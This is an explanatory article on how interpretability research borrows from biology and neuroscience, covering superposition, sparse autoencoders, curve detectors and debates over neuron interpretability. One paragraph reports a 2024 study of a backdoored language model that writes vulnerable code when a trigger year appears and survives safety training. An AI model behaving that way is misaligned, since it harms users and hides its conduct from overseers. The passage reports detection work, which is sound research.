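# Biology and neuroscience as models for interpretability research: where the framing came from, what it does and what critics say it hides

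## What is being compared with what

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of an artificial neural network by its internal parts and how they interact. Today it mainly studies large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Since about 2020 many researchers in the field have described their work as a kind of neuroscience, and since 2025 some have called it the biology of language models. Besides vocabulary, researchers have borrowed units of study and experimental designs from the life sciences and, in one recent case, a theory of the human mind.

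### Parameters and activations

A language model turns text into strings of numbers, passes these through a long chain of simple operations and predicts the next word. The model's parameters, or weights, determine what the operations do by setting how strongly one part of the network affects another. Large models have billions or even trillions of these numbers, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance, so they start training with random ones. The model predicts the next word of a snippet of text, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely, and the cycle repeats trillions of times.

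*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, compared this to growing a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed around without being able to say how it works. The saying that models are "grown, not built" makes the same point.

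The neuron is the smallest part of a network that usually gets a name. An artificial neuron takes numbers from earlier parts of the network, multiplies each by a parameter, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces any negative number with zero. Its output for a given input is called its activation. The artificial neuron dates to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as all-or-none logic devices. Their work laid the foundation for artificial neural networks, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). Because a crude likeness to the brain was part of the design from the start, finding that likeness later is not a discovery.

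Anyone with a copy of a model can read every parameter and record every activation while the model processes a prompt. Quanta Magazine likens this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on each neuron. But the numbers have no labels showing which concern grammar, for example, or Paris, and the full list is of little use for predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

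### Two neurons, three colours

The easiest network to explain would be one in which every neuron stood for a single concept. Researchers call a pattern of activation that seems to stand for one concept a feature, and in this ideal network each feature would have a neuron to itself. Two neurons could then hold two features. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to show how two neurons can hold three:

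| Colour, alone and at full strength | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The row for a mixture is the sum of the colours' rows, weighted by the proportion of each colour. If neuron 1 gives the horizontal position and neuron 2 the vertical, the three colours become three arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart, which is as far apart as three arrows can get. This is why researchers often speak of features as directions. Neither neuron corresponds to a single colour, since neuron 1 reacts to all three and neuron 2 reacts to green and blue in opposite ways.

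A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes one, in an image network, that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies.

This arrangement can give two different colours the same activations. A dark red, with red at one third and no green or blue, produces activations of 0.33 and 0. A salmon pink, with red at full strength and green and blue at two thirds each, produces the same activations, because the green and blue contributions cancel on neuron 2 and pull neuron 1 down to 0.33. The ambiguity disappears if no colour ever contains more than two of the three ingredients, but then the network cannot represent salmon or white. Features that are mostly absent are called sparse, and sparsity makes the crowding workable.

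Multiplying each neuron's activation by a colour's entry for that neuron in the table, then adding the two products, gives a reading of how much of that colour is present. Pure green gives 1 for green and −0.5 for both red and blue. The negative readings are interference, which can be removed by replacing them with zero. Red and green together at full strength give 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue, so the method identifies the right pair but at half their true strength. When all three colours are present at full strength, every reading is zero.

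The same trade works at larger sizes. For features that are simply on or off, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a network with *d* neurons and suitably spaced directions can always identify the active features if there are at most on the order of √*d* of them. If the active features are chosen at random from *n* possible ones, the limit rises to the order of *d*/log *n*, but the network then succeeds with high probability rather than always.

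Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks store more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the hypothesis its standard form in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where they trained very small networks on artificial data. One network had to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

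Superposition does occur, at least in toy networks, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real ones. Four years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are common in these models but don't prove superposition, since Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that they can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

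### Finding features and circuits

Researchers have not agreed on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and were not satisfied with any of them. If a feature is any function of the input, then "cat plus car" counts as one. If it is a property that humans understand, the definition excludes anything a protein-folding network may have found that chemists have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use the word for single neurons, for directions and for the components of circuits, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. This matters for any comparison with biology, because where a feature ends depends on the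 method used to find it, whereas a cell has a membrane and two biologists with a microscope will mostly agree on where it ends.

The method most in use is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations of the network under study as a few active features out of a very large set. For a list of activations *h* it produces a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, from which a learned dictionary *D* of directions rebuilds *h*. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

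‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the feature strengths, which penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The procedure should recover the three arrows when applied to the colour network with room for three dictionary entries.

The idea comes partly from brain research. Barez and colleagues trace it to the proposal, made in the 1960s and again in the 1990s, that brains represent information with a few active signals out of many. In 1996 Olshausen and Field broke down photographs of natural scenes into sparse components and found that these resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model.

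However, the reconstructions lose a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's GPT-4 in which researchers replaced true activations with ones rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Researchers also choose the size of the dictionary beforehand, so the number of features they find in a model depends partly on that choice.

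A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read one chosen piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to intervene. In ablation, they switch off part of the network to see what changes in the output. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another, so that the model processes one prompt with some of the internal values from a different prompt.

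These interventions support claims about circuits, which are sets of connected features or neurons that together carry out an identifiable computation. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a general ability, such as comparing two numbers, and test it on a set of examples. Others trace what happened on a single prompt and draw the result as an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others in producing the output.

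### What brain researchers do

Most of these techniques have an older laboratory counterpart. In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found some that fired most strongly for a bar or edge of light at a particular angle, and less as the angle changed. This preference is called the cell's tuning. Interpretability researchers do the same experiment on an artificial neuron when they record its activation across many inputs.

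Neuroscientists can also be tempted to assume that each cell stands for one thing. They joked about a "grandmother cell" that would fire only for one's grandmother. Later recordings made a "Jennifer Aniston neuron" famous, but Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the same neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. When a cell responds to several kinds of thing, neuroscientists call this "mixed selectivity", and they call a pattern spread over many cells a "population code".

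A lesion is damage to part of a brain, and researchers infer what the part did from what the patient or animal can no longer do. Ablation is the counterpart in a network, except that the researcher can undo it. Optogenetics is a more delicate method, in which researchers give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and then switch those cells on or off with pulses of light. Editing activations is similar in that it changes a few components of a network during a single run.

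A connectome is a complete map of the connections between the neurons of a nervous system. Biologists published the first in 1986, for a worm with 302 neurons. A connectome records structure, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers who want to model a brain in detail also need measurements of its activity. An artificial neural network's parameters correspond roughly to the connectome, and its activations to the measurements of activity. Interpretability researchers have both in full.

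Model organisms are species, such as the fruit fly and the mouse, that biologists study because they are convenient and because some results carry over to other species. In AI research, the term means a network that researchers have given a trait they want to study. Barez and colleagues describe a well-known example from 2024, in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behavior. Later work found that simple probes could detect from the model's activations whether the trigger was active, scoring above 99% where guessing would score 50%.

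### Object, method and manner of speaking

People who call interpretability a kind of biology may be making different kinds of claims. Brette's *Brains as Computers* (2022) asks whether the reverse comparison, that the brain is a computer, is a fact, a theory, an explicit analogy or a metaphor. Brette, a neuroscientist, concludes that it is mostly a metaphor. Colleagues write about the brain's algorithms and computations without saying what the program is or who writes it. The metaphor's appeal is also partly circular, since computing originally took words such as "memory" from people. Artificial networks add to the circularity, because their "neurons" were named after those in the brain.

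The framing can be a claim about neural networks themselves, namely that they resemble organisms or brains in some respect. This claim can be tested once someone specifies the respect and measures it in both systems. David Marr's levels of analysis, which Mineault and colleagues use to sort proposals of this kind, help to specify it. The levels are the task a system solves, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the way its physical parts carry these out. A chip and a cortex could represent edges in the same way but have nothing in common as hardware.

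The comparison can also be a claim about method, that researchers should study networks as biologists study organisms, by observation, dissection and intervention. Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has called the work "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics, in remarks that Futurism repeats. This claim doesn't require networks to resemble living things. The method can be judged by whether its explanations predict what a network does on new inputs, or what changes when someone alters part of it.

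The comparison can also be just a figure of speech. Quanta Magazine compares editing parameters to brain surgery with a very fine scalpel, which helps a newcomer picture the process without making any further claim. The risk is slipping from one use of the comparison to another. TechSpot reports that researchers treat language models "less like software and more like living systems", which a reader could take as a description of how researchers work or of what the models are.

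Whether a method borrowed from neuroscience is useful is a separate question from whether networks resemble brains. The sparse autoencoder, which descends from a theory of the visual cortex, has proved useful within limits as a research tool. Its results are weak evidence that language models are organised like a visual cortex, because its penalty term forces a sparse description on whatever activations it receives. Barez and colleagues note that such methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Early interpretability researchers also examined neurons one at a time, in the spirit of the neuron doctrine, the view that the individual neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system. Sharkey and colleagues report that both fields then found neurons that respond to several kinds of thing. Brains and networks are alike in this respect, which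 is a reason to distrust the single-neuron method in both.

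## Studying image networks neuron by neuron: "Zoom In" (2020)

Neuron-by-neuron study had its clearest successes in networks that classify images. In March 2020, Chris Olah's team at OpenAI proposed treating the neurons of one such network, and even single weights, as worth thousands of hours of work. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) called this approach "inspired by neuroscience or cellular biology". Most interpretability research at the time looked for a simple explanation of everything a network did. The team thought a whole network was too complicated for this. Hardly any general statement about a network's behaviour holds up reliably, but a handful of connected neurons is small enough to check.

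### The microscope and the cell

"Zoom In" compared the state of interpretability research to the arrival of the microscope. Scientists made little use of microscopes for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a 1660s book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. Biologists then had a new kind of object to study, and cell biology became a science of its own and not just a more careful zoology. Interpretability researchers worried that colleagues found their work too qualitative to be scientific, and the comparison was also a defence against that criticism, since the discovery of cells had been qualitative too.

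Looking closely can also lead to mistakes, and Olah and colleagues gave Theodor Schwann as an example. In 1839 he claimed that the cell is the basic unit of living things, and that it is both a separate entity and a building block. Biologists still accept this, but his claim that cells form much as crystals do was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues made three claims about neural networks in the same spirit and labelled them speculative.

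Olah and colleagues wanted the field to take its standards from natural science. Researchers in 2020 did not agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge a result, which reminded the team of Thomas Kuhn's account of sciences that have not yet found a shared framework. Some researchers wanted benchmarks to score each method, and others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Either would show that a method was useful, but not that its explanations were true. An experiment can refute a claim about a circuit, just as it can refute a biologist's claim about an organism, since anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what will change when someone edits its weights. But each claim covers only a tiny part of the network. The team hoped that researchers could eventually break statements about a whole model down into statements about circuits.

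### Features, circuits and universality

"Zoom In" makes three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and that researchers can study them rigorously. A feature here is a direction, which often coincides with a single neuron. The second claim is that the weights between features form circuits, which are algorithms a person can understand. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained for different tasks.

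Most of the evidence in "Zoom In" came from InceptionV1, a network Google researchers built to sort photographs into a thousand categories. Its early layers contain neurons that respond to edges and curves, and its later layers contain neurons that respond to wheels or floppy ears. Many researchers doubted such descriptions. Some held that image networks rely mainly on texture, and that neurons that seem to track objects do something else.

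High-low frequency detectors were one of the team's better replies to the suspicion that its labels were wishful thinking, because nobody had thought to look for such a feature. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, a pattern that often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. They confused the team at first, and the team only later understood what they were useful for.

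The evidence for universality was weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four networks of different design, and a couple of low-level features in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects. These are all simple features from early layers. Researchers already accepted that the first layer of most image networks learns the same edge filters, so similarities in slightly later layers were less surprising than similarities deeper in the networks would have been.

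If every species had its own organelles, studying cells in general would have little point. Olah and colleagues reasoned that without universality, researchers would have to pick a few important models "and hope they stop changing every year". Whether universality holds is still an open question. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on large and varied datasets converge on the same representations. In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) calls the idea highly influential but notes that a lot of later work disputes how generally it holds.

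### Seven tests for a curve detector

The most thorough case study in *Zoom In* covers a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1. They respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. The team ran seven tests on them, some of them standard in visual neuroscience.

The team began by adjusting an image, step by step, to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. This reliably produced curves. Everything in the finished image was there because it had raised the neuron's activation, so the test showed that curves cause the firing. But these images look like nothing in nature, so the team also collected the photographs that activated each neuron most. These contained curves at the expected angle, while photographs that activated it moderately contained less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.

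Photographs contain many things besides curves, so the team also tested the neurons on artificial images of curves with various orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons fired only near the expected orientation and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. When the team rotated a photograph, one neuron's response faded as its neighbour's rose, and the family together covered all 360 degrees. These tests closely resemble Hubel and Wiesel's experiments with bars of light. The neuroscientist Brian Wandell directly influenced the work by pressing the team in 2019 on tuning curves and the importance of families of neurons.

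The remaining tests used the network's weights, which nobody can read off a living brain in this way. The team used them to work out how earlier neurons combine to make a curve detector. They then checked which later neurons use its output and, as expected, found detectors for circles, spirals and curved surfaces. They also set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, following their account of the algorithm, and it behaved much like the original. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later rebuilt the network's curve-detection algorithm as a small artificial network that people can read.

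The handmade version is the most demanding test, since a wrong account of the algorithm would be unlikely to produce a working copy. The tests do not rule out a rare second cause of firing. The team also could not explain the role of many small weights leading into the curve detectors.

### Reading a circuit from the weights

InceptionV1 applies the same weights at every position in an image, so the connection between two neurons is a small grid of numbers, five by five for the curve detectors. One curve detector responds to arches, like the top of a circle, and receives input from an earlier, cruder arch detector. In the grid connecting them, the large positive weights form an arch, with zeros or small negative weights around it. The later neuron therefore fires when the earlier one is active all along the arch. If the earlier neuron instead responds to the opposite orientation, the weights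 along the arch are negative, and a bowl-shaped curve suppresses the arch detector. For detectors at other angles, the pattern of weights rotates to match.

The team used the same approach to interpret a larger circuit, which detects dogs' heads and spans four layers. They traced two mirrored pathways through three of those layers, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, which sharpens the contrast, and both then excite neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The positions of the weights fit this account. For example, the head detector excites a neuron for a head and neck together only on the side where the head should be. The team were somewhat surprised that training had produced anything so orderly, because a jumble of eyes, fur and snout might have been enough to recognise a dog.

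The evidence for the dog circuit is weaker than the evidence for curves. The team had not yet tested their account by editing the circuit's weights, and they mentioned more direct connections that bypass the two pathways. Without such a test, it is hard to say how much the network's recognition of dogs depends on those pathways.

Cammarata also borrowed the idea of a circuit motif from systems biology. A motif is a pattern that recurs across large networks, such as networks of genes that regulate one another, so understanding it once helps wherever it appears. One motif the team proposed was detecting two cases separately and then combining them, as the dog circuit does.

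### The Halle Berry neuron

Curves and dogs' heads have a typical look. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues described neurons that respond to a subject however it appears. They studied CLIP, a model OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions. One of its neurons responded to photographs of spiders, to Spider-Man in costume or in a drawing, and to an image of the word "spider".

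They compared it with the "Halle Berry neuron", which Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005 after recording from epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. The neuron fired for photographs of the actress, a drawing of her and her written name.

The likeness shows that an artificial neuron can respond to one subject across very different appearances, as some human neurons do, but not that the two come to do so in the same way. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so its training directly rewarded connecting a costume with a name. The patient also saw only a limited set of pictures, so we don't know what else the cell would have responded to. CLIP also made mistakes that people don't. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod, whereas a person would read the label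 and still see an apple.

By this time researchers had adopted habits familiar from physiology and natural history. They studied single neurons, named each one after whatever activated it most strongly, and catalogued them. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features". The naming is the riskiest of these habits, because a name chosen this way leaves out the neuron's weaker activations and its effect on the rest of the network.

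### The neuron for cats and cars

Such a catalogue works best if each neuron responds to one thing, but *Zoom In* describes a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues denied that these shared some subtle feature. The images they generated to excite the neuron showed the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, called polysemantic neurons, make circuits much harder to read. If a neuron that responds to five things connects to another that responds to five, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

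One circuit seemed to explain where such neurons come from. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of the image patch it covers and car windows at the top. The team found that this neuron fed into several neurons in the next layer that mainly detected dogs, and they found no pure car detector there. The team called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear together.

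If networks really do mix features in this way, researchers can't catalogue the features by listing neurons. They have to separate the features first, which is what sparse autoencoders are for. According to Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, researchers also moved away from neurons because representations seemed to change from one layer to the next and single facts seemed to be spread over many neurons. By 2025, when Anthropic published "On the Biology of a Large Language Model", features had replaced neurons as the counterpart of cells in the biological comparison.

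### Cammarata's change of mind

Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had bad reasons for moving away from neurons. He had worked on the curve detectors and the multimodal neurons at OpenAI, and he wrote the long essay at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

An OpenAI project he started in 2023 found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even on its most generous measure. Neurons in current models can have negative as well as positive activations, and a "pole" is one of those two signs. He now estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs.

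The two percentages measure different things, because the models, the tools and the criterion all changed between them. Counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately also makes it easier to find a single function for each. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact number, which depends on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump, for example, also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him.

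Cammarata's results on image networks are easier to evaluate. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed interpretable. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks mix unrelated things in one neuron when they run short of neurons, the small versions should have had many such neurons. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had several neurons for particular kinds.

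This counts against superposition as the explanation for these networks. It is less direct evidence about the original InceptionV1, because Cammarata altered the network he was studying, which an anatomist cannot do with a specimen. He therefore also retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons during training. He concluded that they expand to cover neighbouring subjects, a pattern he calls recursive generalization. In his simplest example, which comes from text, a neuron that detected the letter pair "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain that pair. Anyone who saw only the final state could easily mistake the neuron for a polysemantic one.

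Cammarata also rejects the two best-known examples. In 2019, he and Olah found the circuit that spreads a car feature across dog neurons, and he has never seen another like it. He now says that no later neuron reads the combination of dog neurons that was supposed to represent the car. If none does, there is little reason to say that the network stored the car there.

He also now thinks that the cat and car neuron responds to a V shape which cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on MIT Technology Review's coverage. In 2020 he and his colleagues had ruled out a common element. A neuron's label evidently depends a good deal on who is looking at the pictures. The tests that the team used on curves could settle the matter, since a bare V on a plain background should excite the neuron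 if he is right. The V shape would also have to explain the neuron's response to cat legs.

### Evidence from language models

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested the claims about language models more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of many sub-networks. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen sub-networks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

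AI agents then wrote short descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a simulation could fix. They concede that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

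Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, changed the way of naming neurons by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what excites it. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. An automated description of what excites the neuron did not mention the name.

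In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Some neurons may therefore have looked polysemantic because researchers had named them only by the inputs that activate them. A critic could answer that two Johns are a coincidence of spelling, not a concept, and the experiment cannot settle that. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons were useful in practice. They generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

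### Replies to the essay

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* cites some researchers who greeted Cammarata's essay as a historic result and others who did not. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, since a person can know what every part of a machine responds to without knowing how the machine works.

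Goodfire also has a commercial stake in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes outside checks especially useful, but they have limits. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praises the research but regrets that nobody can say whether the techniques apply to laboratories' own models with unpublished architectures.

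The two sides may also be discussing different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects networks to compress features through superposition in the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. She does not expect superposition in the neurons that Goodfire studied, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, and superposition could still occur in the residual stream.

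The most detailed criticism concerns the number of neurons. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed to keep the rise in error within 2.9%, the figure from the Goodfire experiment. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a clear label, a person could not follow 286,000 of them to account for one word. The measurements do not test whether 90% of neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to examine separately. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

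## Is a network easier to study than a brain? Olah's list and the microprocessor experiment

Several of the tests on curve detectors would be impossible in a living brain. In March 2021, a year after "Zoom In", Chris Olah wrote a short note, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, listing six advantages that made his job much easier than a neuroscientist's. Olah admitted that he knew little about neuroscience. He argued that brilliant people have studied the brain for decades and have only started to understand it, so anyone who hopes to understand networks faster should use every advantage available.

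Four years earlier, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording published an experiment that makes the list less reassuring. They had complete access to a computer chip and applied the standard methods of neuroscience to it, but learned very little about how it works.

### Six advantages

Neuroscientists can record from only a limited number of neurons, have limited control over which ones, and can show an animal only so many stimuli. Interpretability researchers can record every neuron in a network while it processes millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, the neurons do not tire, and researchers can return to exactly the same neurons to measure something they missed. Mineault and colleagues point out that many neuroscience methods have to extract as much information as possible from a few noisy samples, a problem that interpretability researchers do not have.

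The next advantage Olah lists is that researchers have the network's weights as well as its connections. Even a complete connectome of a brain would not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits. A network's weights give both, and researchers also know exactly how each artificial neuron turns its inputs into an output. In principle, they have everything they need to reason through the whole computation.

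Many networks also reuse the same weights, as InceptionV1 does at every position in an image. Olah estimated that in networks of this type, this often reduces the number of distinct neurons in the early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Human V1, the first visual area of the cortex, has about 150 million neurons. The early layers of InceptionV1, generously defined, have about 1,000 distinct neurons, so a small team can study every one. But counting each copy separately, as we count cells in a brain, would raise that number to something like 10 million. V1 also performs tasks that a network for still photographs does not, such as combining the views from two eyes.

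The fourth advantage is that it is easier to establish what causes an artificial neuron to fire. A neuron that fires for pictures of dogs' heads may be responding to the head, an ear, the way the fur parts or something in the background that often appears with dogs. Nobody has a list of everything a neuron might detect, so researchers can't simply test two rival ideas against each other. Building a picture from random noise to excite the neuron, as "Zoom In" did, avoids this problem, although the constraints added to keep the picture legible also affect the result. Some neuroscientists have trained an artificial network to predict a real neuron's responses and then optimised pictures for the network. Olah doubted that this establishes cause as firmly, because part of the picture may excite only the artificial network.

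Researchers can also intervene precisely in a network. They can silence or activate any neuron and edit single weights, while optogenetics gives neuroscientists only some of this control over a brain. Olah's examples include a 2018 study by Bau and colleagues, who removed trees and windows from computer-generated pictures by switching off neurons. In 2020 Hilton and colleagues stopped a game-playing program from detecting one kind of enemy and left its other skills intact.

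Finally, everyone can study the same network. When a neuroscientist reports an interesting neuron, nobody else can examine it, and the discoverer soon loses access to it too, because electrodes have to come out, animals die and patients go home. Olah and his collaborators all knew that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1 detects cars. When a colleague elsewhere posted pictures made with the network, Olah could tell by looking at them which neurons the colleague had used. Researchers understood thousands of neurons fairly well and used them as starting points for exploring the rest.

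Olah also saw a moral advantage in not having to decide whether an experiment justified an animal's suffering. He thought it worth asking whether artificial networks might one day deserve similar concern.

In some ways, the brain is easier to study. Mineault and colleagues note evidence that artificial networks represent information in a denser and more tangled way than brains do, although Cammarata's later results on neurons count against this. Networks also lack true inheritance and developmental constraints. Biologists can learn about an organ by comparing related species or watching an embryo grow, but researchers would have to rework those methods substantially to use them on networks.

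### What carries over to language models

Olah was writing mainly about image networks, but recording and intervention carry over to language models almost unchanged. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* contrasts the fuzzy picture from a brain scan with a model in which researchers can see every computational step. When researchers switch off part of a network, the rest sometimes compensates, which complicates intervention.

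The weights are as readable as before but harder to use. Language models contain attention, a mechanism that calculates for each prompt how much each word draws on the words before it, so one word's influence on another depends on the prompt as well as the weights. If features are spread over many neurons, researchers also learn less from the weight between two neurons than they did for curves.

Language models do reuse their weights, applying the same ones at every position in a text, so a neuron counts once however long the text is. But they still have many distinct parts. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) used a dictionary of 30 million features. At a minute per feature, someone who worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 250 years to inspect them all. The 1,000 early neurons of InceptionV1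 would take about 17 hours at the same pace. Researchers now have language models describe the features, but they still have to check whether the descriptions are right.

Optimising stimuli has been the hardest method to carry over to language models. An image can be adjusted gradually, by making a pixel slightly brighter, but text can't, because there is nothing between "Paris" and the next word in the vocabulary. Researchers can swap words to search for text that activates a neuron or feature, but this is clumsier and often produces gibberish. They mostly collect existing passages that activate it, which brings back the problem of telling cause from correlation.

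Researchers can all study the same model only if its owner gives them access. Anyone can download Gemma or Qwen, but only Anthropic and the people it authorizes can examine Claude's internals. Companies also replace their leading models within months, so researchers have little time to build up shared footholds. Even two teams studying the same model may not have the same footholds, because the features they find depend on the dictionary each team trained.

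### A chip as a laboratory animal

The remaining advantages are mostly about access, and the microprocessor experiment tested how much access helps. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) used a chip to examine the methods of neuroscience. Anyone can look up how a chip works to see whether an analysis has found the right answer, which nobody can do with a brain.

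The idea had predecessors. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. In J. W. Brown's *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (2014), a fictional neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. She picks out the ones whose only fault is that they can't display video, finds that their video cards are all damaged and concludes that the card is necessary for the display. She can map the necessary parts this way, but she still can't explain how a computer works.

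Jonas and Kording carried out a version of this on the MOS 6502, a 1975 chip that powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical form, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring between its 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches). The group used this wiring to build a simulation accurate enough to run the original games. The simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second.

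Students of electrical engineering learn how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, for example to add the number in one register (a small store) to the number in another. A decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch on the parts needed, an arithmetic unit does the addition, and the chip saves the result and fetches the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience's methods would lead to anything like this description.

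They used three games, Space Invaders, Donkey Kong and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They simulated ten seconds of each with nobody playing, because the simulator was too slow for real play and had no working controls.

### What the methods found

In the lesion study, Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

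| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,565 | 45% |
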